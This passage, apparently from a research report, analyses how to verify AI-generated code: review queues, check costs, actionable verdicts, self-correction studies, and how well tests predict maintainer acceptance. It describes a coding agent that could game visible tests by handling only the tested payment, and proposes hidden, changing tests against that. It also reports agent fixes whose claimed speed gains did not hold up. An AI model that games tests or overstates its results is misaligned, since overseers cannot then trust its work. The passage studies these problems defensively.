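Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, s is the average length of a review, and v measures how much reviews vary in length (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The formula assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady average rate. The example also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 days, so there are many short reviews and a few long ones, and v equals 1.

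With 8 arrivals a day, the wait is 0.8/0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4 days, or 0.5 days including the review. With 9.5 arrivals, the wait is 0.95/0.05 × 0.1 = 1.9 days, or 2 days including the review. At 9.9 arrivals a day the total reaches 10 days, and at 10 the queue grows without limit. The reviewer can't use idle time from a quiet morning to handle a busy afternoon, so a reviewer with almost no spare time takes very long to clear a backlog.

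Variation in review length adds to the delay. At 9.5 arrivals a day, the total delay would fall from 2 days to about 1 if every review took the same time, and rise to 3.9 days with a mix where v = 3. Splitting very large changes can therefore shorten the delay even if the total reading stays the same. Adding a second, equally fast reviewer to the same queue would cut the total from 2 days to about 0.13, or roughly an hour of an eight-hour day.

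Repeated rounds of review use the same capacity. Zhong and colleagues (*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations and found that people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If each round counts as an arrival, 8 rounds a day become 8.94, and the average time for one round rises from 0.5 to 0.95 days.

Errors missed in review can lead to long repairs that delay every task behind them. In an example by Bartolucci and Vivo, people need an hour to do a task by hand. Reviewing an AI draft takes them half an hour, but 15 per cent of drafts contain a missed error that later takes about 2.3 hours to repair. The average human time per task still falls to 0.85 hours. But when one task arrives every two hours, their formula shows the average wait rising from 0.55 hours without AI to 0.71 with it. When nine tasks arrive every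 ten hours, AI shortens the wait from 5 hours to 3.1, because saving time on the average task matters most when people are busy almost all the time. These figures are calculated from assumed times, not measured in a workplace.

A busy reviewer may also check less. In the same model, the reviewer estimates each draft's chance of containing an error and passes it unread if that chance is below a threshold:

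threshold = θ/(κK)

θ is the cost of an hour of review, including the delay to other work, κ is how quickly review removes errors, and K is the cost of an error that escapes. A longer queue raises θ, so the reviewer lets riskier drafts through. In one example, a riskier mix of drafts raises the threshold from 10.6 to 32.9 per cent. A company that watches only review times might see no problem, because the false-pass rate has risen instead.

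*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that when submissions keep growing and reviewing capacity doesn't, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of submissions that humans review falls towards zero. No scheduling method avoids this limit. A team that can review 10 changes a day can cover all of 10 daily submissions but only an eighth of 80. Better tools could raise the team's capacity, but to stop that share from falling, they would have to keep raising it as fast as submissions grow.

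### What a late verdict costs

One problem with delay is that more work gets built on an error. In the queue example, about 4 more changes arrive while an average change awaits its verdict when changes come in at 8 a day, and 19 when they come in at 9.5 a day. If a quarter of those use the new retry code, a fault in it affects one later change in the first case and about five in the second, and the company has to recheck or rewrite those too. An agent that doesn't pause for review can add affected changes much faster than a person could.

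Slow feedback is also a problem when an action can't be undone. The company can reverse a code change in minutes, but a refund doesn't undo the overdraft that a second charge caused. A verdict that arrives after such an action can only limit further harm.

A company can hold an action until the check is complete, or act first and check afterwards. Suppose a check takes two hours and catches every fault, and 5 of 100 changes are faulty. Holding all the changes delays the 95 good ones by a total of 190 hours. Releasing them first exposes customers to faulty code for a total of 10 hours. Releasing first would be worth it if the faults only misaligned a button, but probably not if they charged customers twice. The company could also hold only the risky part, by putting the new code on a test server immediately but keeping it away from real bank cards until the check is complete.

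### When a slow check is worth the wait

Papamarkou and colleagues studied how an agent should decide whether to run an expensive check. Their controller, the program that chooses the agent's next step, keeps an estimate b of the probability that the current code is correct. It updates b by Bayes' rule after cheap checks, such as a syntax check, a few public tests or a small model judge. It can then run another cheap check, ask for a new version of the code, run the full test suite, or stop. The study treats the full suite as a perfect oracle. If code that passes earns a reward R and running the suite costs C, the expected value of running it is:

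bR − C

So the suite is worth running only when b is greater than C/R. The study sets R at 100 and compares a slow oracle, whose cost C is 90, with a fast one, whose cost is 5. The slow oracle is worth running only if the code has more than a 90 per cent chance of being correct, compared with 5 per cent for the fast one.

If a generator is right 60 per cent of the time, a pass from a check with a 30 per cent false-pass rate raises the chance that its code is correct to 83 per cent, as calculated earlier. That is too low to justify running the slow oracle. With a false-pass rate of 5 per cent, the chance rises to 97 per cent, and running the slow oracle has an expected value of about 7. With the fast oracle, the agent should skip the cheap checks and run the full suite at once.

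Tests with six models on nine sets of coding tasks fit this pattern. When the oracle cost less than about a tenth of the reward, always running it did best. At moderate costs, it was often enough to run the public tests first and the oracle only after a pass. The Bayesian controller did best when the oracle cost about as much as the reward or more. By the formula, running an oracle that costs more than R is never worthwhile, whatever the value of b, so above that cost the controller's advantage must come from not running it.

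The study assumes that code earns nothing until it passes the oracle. The payment company faces a different choice if it could release the code without the slow check. The check is then worth its cost when:

(1 − b) × share of faults caught × harm of a fault > cost of waiting

Suppose the code has a 97 per cent chance of being correct, the slow check catches 90 per cent of faults, and releasing a fault would cause harm equal to 200 hours of work. The check saves 0.03 × 0.9 × 200 = 5.4 hours on average, so it is worth running if the wait loses less than 5.4 hours of work. The check becomes less valuable as confidence in the code rises. The oracle in the study becomes more valuable, because the agent runs it to collect a reward for good code, while the company runs its check to avoid releasing bad code.

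### Checking a few steps instead of all of them

Checks can also run during a task. A coding agent takes dozens of steps, such as reading a file, editing it or running a test, and a bad step can send it in the wrong direction. Judging only finished attempts can't prevent this, and choosing among three attempts requires running all three. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), the agent proposed several actions at a step, and a verifier chose one before the agent acted.

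In a preliminary study, the model MiniMax-M2.7 served as both the agent and the verifier. The tasks were 500 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Cost is relative to the agent working without a verifier.

| Steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| Every step | 76.0% | 2.32× |
| Every fifth step | 75.0% | 1.39× |
| Closing steps only (4% of all steps) | 76.6% | 1.29× |

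Checking only the final steps led to slightly more solved tasks than checking every step, and it added about a quarter as much cost. Checking less often wasn't enough to get this result, since checking every fifth step cost more and led to fewer solved tasks.

The differences in success are too small to be convincing. The gap between 76.6 and 76.0 per cent is only three tasks, and each setting with a verifier was run only once. The cost of 1.29 also excludes the separate model that identified the closing steps. The saving from checking fewer steps is much clearer than any gain in success, though the study measured the price of running the models, not the time they took.

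Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to decide which steps needed checking and choose among the actions. Across repeated runs, it raised the average success rate from 75.5 to 77.2 per cent while checking 3.4 per cent of steps, at 1.09 times the baseline cost. With a different agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success rose from 72.6 to 74.3 per cent at 1.13 times the cost. These figures exclude the cost of running the small model.

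### When cheap candidates overload expensive tests

In chip design, an agent can write new versions of a circuit faster than simulators, proof tools and engineers can check them. Wang gives a simple condition for keeping up:

λqc/m < 1

The number of machines and the length of each test limit how many candidates can be tested. Four machines running six-hour tests can complete at most 16 a day. If agents produce 20 candidates a day, the machines can test up to 80 per cent of them. If agents produce 200, the machines can test only 8 per cent, and a faster filter has to discard the rest. The filter then determines the outcome for most candidates, so its false rejections matter much more. Wang suggests slowing the agents down when the test queue is full, instead of letting them keep adding to it.

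Faster generation does little to reduce total time when checks take up most of it. In Wang's illustration, a change takes 100 units of time: 20 to write, 10 to coordinate and review, and 70 to check. Writing it 20 times faster reduces the total to 81 units. If only a quarter of the checks need repeating after the change, the total falls to 32.5 units, including 4 to track which earlier results still hold. Earlier results can't always be reused. A one-line edit to a signal that feeds many parts of a chip can alter timing across the whole design and invalidate the earlier timing results.

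Long fabrication times make slow checks easier to justify. If a design fault means another 12 weeks of fabrication, a check that takes an extra week shortens the expected schedule as long as it lowers the chance of a repeat by more than one twelfth, or about 8 percentage points. This ignores the cost of making the chip again.

### Why the fastest check isn't always the best

A faster verdict is better if it is equally informative, because errors have less time to spread, but a faster check is often a different and weaker one. The table shows results from Papamarkou and colleagues for programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for medium-difficulty contest problems. The last column is the pass rate of correct programs minus that of incorrect ones, so a check that scores zero gives no information.

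| Check | Median time | Difference in pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Under 0.001 s | About 0 points |
| Public tests | 0.06 s | 91 points |
| Full hidden tests | 0.25 s | 100 points, by definition |
| Small model judge | 1.74 s | 3 points |

The syntax check is the fastest, but passing it is almost no evidence that a program is correct, because the model nearly always writes valid Python. The slowest check, the judge, is hardly more informative. It saw only the code change and the problem statement and had to answer "pass" or "fail" in a single word, so a more capable judge with more room to reason might do much better. The full tests finish in a quarter of a second on these problems, so there is no reason to substitute either check for them.

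Some claims are slow to check because the evidence takes time to collect. Run times vary, so confirming that a change makes software faster requires repeated measurements of the old and new versions under the same conditions. Qi and colleagues describe a change to the scheduling software Cal.com that an agent said had cut a calculation from 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the speed test, another approved the change, and it was merged 1.1 hours after submission. Nobody reported measuring the speed again. When the researchers re-ran 30 merged fixes of this kind, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 showed no significant gain or made the software slower.

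## Actionability and what to fix

A test of the payment service can fail within a second, but its verdict has low actionability if the coding agent can't tell from it what to change. Actionability also depends on the recipient, since an agent can use a log of requests that the person who approves refunds wouldn't understand.

### From a bare fail to a proposed repair

In the earlier fault, the service saves a payment's key too late, so a retry after a lost reply charges the customer again. A checker could report this fault in six ways. The table orders them by how much information each gives the recipient, assuming everything in them is true.

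| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare fail | "Fail." |
| Score | "1,940 of 2,000 payment sequences passed." |
| Location | "The fault is in the function that charges the card." |
| Reproducible counterexample | "Send a £20 payment with key A, drop the bank's reply, and send the payment again. The test card shows two charges." |
| Diagnosis | "The service saves the key only after the bank replies, so a retry after a lost reply looks like a new payment." |
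| Proposed repair | "Save the key before contacting the bank, and make a retry find out what happened to the first charge." |

The order isn't strict. A score gives little information about the cause of a fault, but it can show that one attempted repair is better than another. In a very large program, knowing the fault's location may save more time than having a counterexample.

More detailed verdicts can also be wrong in more ways. A bare fail is wrong only if there is no fault. A proposed repair can also mistake the cause, leave the fault in place, or break something else. The recipient can check a counterexample by running it to see whether the failure happens.

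A verdict can be strong without being actionable. Suppose a monthly audit of the service correctly finds that customers have paid £400 more than they owed. If the company has deleted its request logs and the audit compares only totals, nobody can tell which customers to refund or which code to fix.

The opposite case is a detailed and persuasive diagnosis that is wrong. A model judge might report that two servers handled the retry at the same moment, name the function responsible and suggest a lock. The agent adds the lock, but customers still pay twice when the bank's reply gets lost. This can be worse than a bare fail, because the company may believe it has fixed the fault.

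### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Early experiments tested whether models could improve their answers without outside feedback. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems had fallen from 95.5 to 89.0 per cent, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions had fallen from 75.8 to 41.8 per cent.

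The results improved when the researchers used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right. GPT-4 then reached 97.5 per cent on the mathematics problems, and GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 per cent on the common-sense questions. The key gave no location or reason, but it kept the models from changing right answers. A bare verdict can therefore be useful if it is correct. (On a multiple-choice question, a fail also rules out one option, which makes the next guess easier.)

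In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) measured finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words, and labelled the first mistake in each solution that had one. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located that mistake, or correctly said there was none, 52.9 per cent of the time.

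The researchers then had PaLM 2 rewrite the step that contained the mistake and continue from there. Some of these solutions had reached the right answer despite the mistake. Across five kinds of task, rewriting the mistaken step corrected 18 to 44 per cent of the wrong answers and spoiled 0 to 11 per cent of the right ones. Rewriting a random step corrected only 5 to 22 per cent of the wrong answers and spoiled 7 to 16 per cent of the right ones. So PaLM 2 could often fix a mistake when told where it was, even without an explanation.

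Whether such revision helps overall depends on how good the work was to begin with. Let c be the share of answers that are right at first, g the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

accuracy after revision = c(1 − s) + (1 − c)g

On the task of tracking shuffled objects, revision corrected 43.9 per cent of wrong answers (g) and made 6.7 per cent of right answers wrong (s). Tyen and colleagues calculate that at those rates, revision would raise an accuracy of 50 per cent to 68.6 per cent but lower an accuracy of 99 per cent to 92.8 per cent. Revision stops improving accuracy when the starting accuracy reaches g/(g + s), or about 87 per cent. The estimate of s is rough because it comes from only 45 right answers.

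Later work has found that models can correct themselves on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models without outside feedback. Gains were largest on SAT, the general form of the 3SAT puzzle, where self-review removed about 66 per cent of errors on average and no model changed more than 2.1 per cent of its answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent on SAT, but only from 11.0 to 13.5 per cent on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test.

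An obvious explanation is that a model can find its own counterexample to a SAT answer by checking each condition, but has nothing similar to check against on an expert question. Finding errors can be hard even with a reference. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the mistake in a mathematics solution even when they had the correct solution.

Stav and colleagues did not compare review with spending the same effort on new attempts, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. The comparison matters because in one test by Huang and colleagues, a majority vote among nine separate answers was right 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 83.0 per cent for a debate between copies of the model that also produced nine answers.

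It is also unclear how self-correction changes as models improve. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors, because stronger models make deeper errors. Stav and colleagues found mixed results. Gemini Pro, the strongest model they tested, corrected all of its few SAT errors but only about 9 per cent of its errors on open-ended reasoning problems, the lowest share among the five models.

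### When an explanation helps and when it hurts

Models repair code better when they have better explanations of what went wrong. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* using 40 programs by GPT-4 that had failed their tests. When GPT-4 tried to repair them using its own explanations, 33.3 per cent of the repairs passed, compared with 52.6 per cent when it used explanations by human programmers.

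The researchers judged GPT-4's explanations obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and people's explanations in 7 of 80. People expressed doubt in 7 of their explanations and GPT-4 in none, so readers could not tell from its tone which of its explanations were wrong.

Olausson and colleagues also compared repairing programs with starting again. Writing 10 programs and repairing each once gave a pass rate about 5 per cent higher, in relative terms, than writing 20 programs from scratch. Writing 2 programs and repairing each 10 times did slightly worse than starting again. A fail verdict without details is enough for someone who plans to discard the work, so the benefit of a more detailed verdict depends on how easily the generator can make another attempt.

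GPT-4 never repaired the 40 programs without an explanation in that experiment, so it can't show whether a bad explanation is worse than none. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It repeats an earlier experiment in which models had one chance to repair each of 394 faulty Python tasks. The table shows the percentage repaired.

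| Feedback | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation written by GPT-4o-mini | 50.2 | 56.0 |
| Warnings from a program that reads the code without running it | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| A general request to repair the code | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Output of the failed tests | 60.4 | 66.6 |

Both models did worse with the smaller model's explanation than with no details. Nobody checked how many of the explanations were wrong, and some may have been accurate but distracting. The warnings may have done harm for a similar reason, since a warning about style can be correct but unrelated to the failure.

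In a smaller Java experiment, test output did not clearly improve repair. GPT-4o-mini repaired 43 of 50 logical faults when told only that the code was wrong and 41 of 50 when given test output, a difference that could easily be chance. The same model had planted the faults, so it may have recognised them easily from the code, in which case a counterexample would add little. The Java test messages also contained little detail.

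Evaluators can measure any check's actionability by giving the same recipient the same faulty work with different verdicts. They should also include some correct work, because a verdict that leads to more repairs may also lead the recipient to break more working parts.

### What a model made of a program checker's output

Automatic tools can provide more reliable evidence than a model's explanation, but the recipient has to interpret it correctly. Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen (2026) studied this in *Beyond QASecClaw* using JBMC, a tool that searches for ways to make a stated condition in a Java program fail. They asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whether the condition always held in each of 32 programs, both with and without giving it JBMC's raw output. The table shows the model's average results over three runs and the results of a fixed rule that used JBMC without a language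 model.

| Method | Correct | Incorrect | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 12.7 | 1 | 18.3 |
| Model with JBMC's output | 22.0 | 7 | 3 |
| Fixed rule, no model | 26 | 0 | 6 |

The output led the model to give definite verdicts far more often, but only about 76 per cent of them were correct, compared with about 93 per cent without the output. Someone who planned to check every verdict might accept this, but a release gate that acted on the verdicts would make seven times as many mistakes.

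The comparison between the model and the fixed rule isn't entirely fair. JBMC uses simplified versions of some Java libraries, so it can report a failure that doesn't happen when the program runs. The fixed rule ran each counterexample and left the case unresolved if the failure didn't occur. The model saw neither the results of those runs nor the complete counterexamples. Its errors may therefore come partly from relying on false reports, and the experiment can't show how it would have handled confirmed evidence.

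False reports can't explain all of the errors, however. The fixed rule left six cases unresolved and got the rest right, while the model made seven errors in each run. So at least one error in each run was on a program where JBMC's evidence was enough for the rule to reach the right answer.

The model gave verdicts but didn't change any code, so the experiment doesn't show whether JBMC's output helps with repair. The experiment also used only one small model, and a stronger one might interpret the output much better.

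Even a valid counterexample is of little use if the recipient misunderstands the question. In a related test, Al Mamun and colleagues gave the model counterexamples they had confirmed by running the programs, and asked whether to accept them as evidence. It rejected 70 to 100 per cent of them. In the responses the researchers inspected, it did so because the program was faulty, which was exactly what the counterexamples showed.

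### False alarms and people's time

People also have to spend time on verdicts that turn out to be wrong. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes new tests for risky code changes before engineers merge them. It looks for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new. Most of these failures are false alarms, either because the engineer meant to change the behaviour or because the test is faulty.

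Two kinds of filter remove weak reports. One applies fixed rules to the test, the code change and the record of the failure. For example, the rules lower a report's score if a broken test runner caused the failure, or if the test requires the code to call some function an exact number of times. They raise the score if the change was only meant to remove unused code, since that shouldn't alter what the program does. The other filter uses several language models to estimate how likely the failure is to reveal an unexpected bug.

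Discarding the lowest-scoring failures cut what people had to review by about 70 per cent. The published precision for these discards is over 98 per cent, but Becker and colleagues point out that this means little when nearly every failure is a false alarm, since a filter that discarded everything would also score well. They believe they discarded no real bugs.

People reviewed the remaining failures and sent 41 reports to engineers. Eight were about real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The other 33 were false alarms, about four for each real bug.

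That rate was acceptable because the reports were easy to dismiss. The team described the change in behaviour instead of sending the test code, and asked whether the engineer expected it. For example, it might ask whether a condition that used to be true should now be false. Engineers said they could dismiss a report of an intended change in a few minutes. At five minutes each, the 33 false alarms would take about 21 minutes of engineers' time per real bug. If engineers had to debug a test for an hour each time, that would rise to about four hours. Neither figure includes the time people spent reviewing failures before they sent the reports.

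These reports contained no diagnosis or proposed repair, but they suited their recipients, who knew what changes they had intended. The same question would work less well for a coding agent that had misread its instructions, because the agent would expect the wrong behaviour. Even for a person, more detail isn't always enough. *DPO-F+* (2025) cites earlier work showing that models' feedback on code is often generic and poorly justified, which makes it hard to act on, especially for beginners.

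### Helping the generator without revealing the test

A verdict that reveals the whole check can help the generator pass it without fixing the fault. If the payment agent sees that a test always uses key A and an amount of £20, it could write code that handles only that payment correctly.

Sion and April would give the agent a counterexample showing the requests that caused the failure, what the service did, and which requirement it violated. They would withhold the test code, the general rule behind the test, and any suggested repair. The verifier can then still use the hidden tests to check whether the agent's repair works in other cases. Withholding the suggested repair also keeps the verifier from judging its own work.

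Withholding the tests means the agent has to find the cause itself, which may take more attempts. It also can't check the test for errors. Sion and April partly address this by letting the agent reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification. In their study, invalid counterexamples did not lead any agent to break a correct program. The study had no faulty programs to repair, so it could not measure whether withholding the tests prevents narrow repairs or how much it slows real ones.

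Each counterexample still reveals one case. If the hidden tests are few and never change, an agent with enough attempts will eventually see most of them. Sion and April allow at most three rounds. The company could also generate new payments after each repair, with different keys, amounts and numbers of retries. A repair that works only for key A would then fail on key B.

### Different failures need different responses

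A failed test sometimes means that the specification needs fixing rather than the code. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) argues that most automatic repair methods assume the program is wrong, when the specification may have led the model to misunderstand what the developer wanted.

| What the company finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A clear requirement fails, and the counterexample reproduces the failure. | The agent repairs the code, and the verifier reruns all the tests. |
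| The test expects something that contradicts the specification. | Someone corrects the test and leaves the code alone. |
| The specification doesn't say whether a repeat request the next morning is a retry. | The company decides, then updates the specification and the tests. |
| The test program crashes before it reaches the payment service. | Someone repairs the test program and marks the result as "not run", not as a fail. |
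| A shop's website creates a new key for every retry. | The company changes the rules for shops or finds another way to recognise retries. |
| No test covers simultaneous retries on different servers. | The verifier adds a test before anyone changes the code. |

A fail with no explanation could hide most of these differences. An agent that treats every fail as a fault in its code might change a correct program to pass a bad test, or guess what the company wants when it should ask.

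In *VERAS*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses its response in a similar way. It works on planning problems, such as scheduling operations in a hospital. If its checks find that a plan breaks a rule, a coding agent repairs the program that produced the plan. If the plan passes but some requirements remain unchecked, a separate agent looks for violations of those. Once a plan has no known violations, the coding agent uses any remaining time to try to improve it, for example by lowering its cost.

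VERAS solved 46 of 107 benchmark tasks, compared with a published result of 38 for OpenAI's Codex agent using the same model. This is limited evidence for choosing responses this way, because the two systems didn't have the same amount of computing, and Ma and colleagues had used results from the benchmark while developing VERAS.

VERAS also reruns its checks after every revision and restores the previous version if the new one breaks more rules. This limits the damage from a wrong diagnosis, but only for rules the checks cover. If the payment agent responds to a false report by adding a lock that slows every payment, tests that count only charges will still pass.

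## Predictive checks and later outcomes

The payment company's tests can show how the service behaves today, but the company also wants to know whether the service will charge anyone twice in the coming months. A check is predictive when someone uses its verdict to forecast an outcome nobody has observed yet. A test that repeats a payment and counts the stored transactions is accurate if it counts them correctly, but its predictive validity depends on how often services that pass it later charge a customer twice.

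A check can be accurate about the present and still forecast badly. The test may correctly find one transaction per key, but then a new shop joins that creates a new key for every retry, so retries can produce duplicate transactions. A check can also forecast well without measuring correctness. If long changes cause more of the company's outages, length predicts outages, even though being 3,000 lines long doesn't make a change wrong.

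### Choosing an outcome and stating a risk

The company has to define "the service works" as something it can count, such as double charges within 90 days, customer complaints, or changes that engineers later reverse. Customers who never read their statements won't complain about double charges, and engineers sometimes reverse a change for business reasons. A verdict may predict one of these outcomes well and another badly, so a figure for predictive validity means little unless it is reported with the outcome, the period and the kind of work.

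Forecasts are most useful as probabilities. Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 changes cause an incident. A reviewer who gives every change a 5 per cent risk is calibrated, meaning that incidents happen about as often as the stated risks imply, but these forecasts don't help anyone decide which changes to examine. Another reviewer gives 200 changes a risk of 20 per cent and the other 800 a risk of 1.25 per cent. If 40 incidents come from the 200 and 10 from the 800, this reviewer is also calibrated, and examining only the 200 would cover 40 of the 50 incidents.

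A reviewer can also rank changes well by risk but misstate the risks, which leads to bad decisions about further checks. In the earlier calculation, a slow check saved an average of 5.4 hours on code with a 97 per cent chance of being correct. If code that the reviewer rates at 97 per cent is correct only 85 per cent of the time, the check saves an average of 27 hours, and the company may wrongly skip it.

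### Outcomes that nobody sees

A company finds out how work performs in use only if it releases the work. Statisticians call the resulting data selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court may want to predict whether a defendant would miss the trial, but if the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have missed it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem in medicine to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be biased when only selected patients have the definitive examination.

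The weaker check in the earlier example passed 570 correct outputs and 120 defective ones out of 1,000. If the company releases all 690 and eventually finds every fault, it can calculate that 83 per cent of passes were correct. It can't calculate the false-pass rate, because that depends on how many of the 310 rejected outputs were defective. If 280 were, the check passed 30 per cent of the defective outputs. If none were, the check passed every defective output and rejected only correct ones. The company's records of released work would be the same in both cases.

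One solution is to investigate a random sample of the rejected work, on a test server if releasing it would be dangerous. If a thorough investigation of 31 rejected outputs finds 28 defective, the company can estimate that 280 of all 310 rejected outputs were defective. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) mentions another method, which uses differences between decision-makers. A lenient reviewer releases some changes that a strict one would have blocked, so the outcomes of those changes become visible. This works only if the two reviewers receive similar changes.

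### From passing tests to acceptance by maintainers

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported an experiment on whether passing a benchmark's tests predicts that a software project's maintainers would accept a code change. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, takes its problems from open-source projects. METR recruited four active maintainers of those projects, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 reference changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them the source of any change. They said whether they would accept each change or request revisions, and why.

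Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate for AI changes was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests.

METR needed this adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the reference changes, all of which their own projects had merged. It divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted scores 50. Without the adjustment, the average gap is 34.9 points. The adjusted and unadjusted gaps together imply that about 58 per cent of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23 per cent, which the adjustment raises to 33.

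Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI changes as often as they rejected reference changes, and that they never accept a bad one. Let q be the share of test-passing AI changes that are really acceptable, and f the chance that a maintainer accepts an unacceptable one. Then:

share accepted = 0.68q + f(1 − q)

The maintainers accepted roughly 39 per cent of the AI changes that had passed the tests. This puts q at about 58 per cent if f is zero, as the adjustment assumes, and at about 51 per cent if f is 10 per cent. The adjustment also overstates q if the projects have raised their standards, since some reference changes would then deserve rejection today. It understates q if the maintainers recognised reference changes from their own projects and accepted them for that reason.

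The 68 per cent figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 54 to 80 per cent, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty. Inconsistent reviewing is still unlikely to explain the gap, which would disappear only if maintainers accepted about 39 per cent of reference changes.

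Inconsistent reviewing also limits how well any check can predict a maintainer's decision. A check that correctly identified every acceptable change would still seem wrong about a third of them. Many of the disagreements were probably over finishing touches, since the maintainers on average rated the reference changes as 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable.

Maintainers rejected some AI changes that passed the tests because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so those passes were false. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests didn't examine. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so passing the tests predicted acceptance much better in some projects than in others.

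Tests can also reject work that a maintainer would accept. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem. However, the 31 changes were not a random sample. OpenAI's *separating signal from noise coding evaluations* also warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution.

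METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't have produced acceptable work. Each had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after a reviewer's feedback. METR expects better prompting would fix many of the style problems. The models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, so the gap may be quite different for current ones. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, although METR told them the changes had passed tests.

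### Whether a merge shows that the work is good

METR's outcome is acceptance by a maintainer, and maintainers can be wrong. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged performance fixes, and only 18 delivered the claimed improvement. They chose fixes they could run in isolation from a collection of 1,262 by six coding agents. They warn that small, self-contained fixes may lose their gains more easily than others, so the failure rate for all merged fixes could be lower.

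In 14 of the 30, the merged code also behaved differently from the old code in ways that its description didn't mention. For example, a faster search in the java-util library missed a key if someone had added the keys in descending order. The tests that came with the fixes gave little protection. Of the 28 sets of tests that ran on the old code, 17 passed there too, so they couldn't distinguish the improved code from the original. Another test, from elsewhere in the collection of 1,262, allowed 100 milliseconds for a calculation that took the old code about 0.04 milliseconds.

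Qi and colleagues found no sign that fixes with tests or measurements did better, as they should have if maintainers had judged each fix mainly on evidence that it worked. Maintainers merged 55 per cent of the fixes that changed a test and 58 per cent of those that didn't, and rejected fixes came with a reported measurement slightly more often than merged ones. The agent's history in the repository predicted acceptance much better. Acceptance was 31 per cent where the agent had submitted work to the project before but had none merged, and 70 per cent where the project had merged at least 20 of its changes.

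The project's treatment of agents in general mattered even more.

| Share of earlier agent changes that the project had merged | Performance fixes accepted |
|---|---|
| 40% or less | 33% |
| Between 40% and about 90% | 57% |
| Over about 90% | 84% |

Someone could therefore predict merges fairly well without reading the code. A checker that appears to predict merges may have learned only which projects tend to accept agents' work, so evaluators should test whether it can distinguish merged from rejected work within one project.

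A merge may also involve little scrutiny. People who use Codex, Cursor or Claude Code usually merge their own agent's fixes, often within an hour. The owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js took four minutes to merge a fix that was supposed to store the result of a calculation for reuse. The new code never filled in the field it used to recognise stored results, so it repeated the calculation every time for audio that the program had decoded itself.

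The content of a fix is still related to whether it is merged. Deletions made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes than in rejected ones, even within the same project. A model judge compared 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix from the same project and agent. Without being told the outcomes, it picked the merged fix in 33 pairs, mostly citing readability and simpler changes. Some of these public changes may have been in the judge's training data.

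Qi and colleagues also re-ran 23 rejected fixes that had reported a measurement, and the claimed gain held up in only 6. That is a lower share than the 18 of 30 for merged fixes, but the two tests were too different to show that maintainers recognise good fixes. The rejected fixes had three runs per version instead of 12, mostly on workloads that an AI agent had devised, and had to meet a different standard for success. A fair comparison would apply the same test to random samples of merged and rejected fixes.

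### How long merged code survives

Other researchers follow code after the merge and measure how long it lasts before someone changes it. Their results conflict. Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines survive longer than those from every agent they studied, while Xia and Miller found similar rates of change for both. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much such results depend on the method. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories and analysed them in 88 ways.

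The main measure is the hazard ratio, which compares how likely agent-written and human-written code is to be changed at any moment, if it hasn't been changed already. A ratio above 1 means agent-written code is changed sooner. The estimate varies widely for Devin, an agent to which developers delegate whole tasks.

| How the researchers compared Devin's code with human code | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
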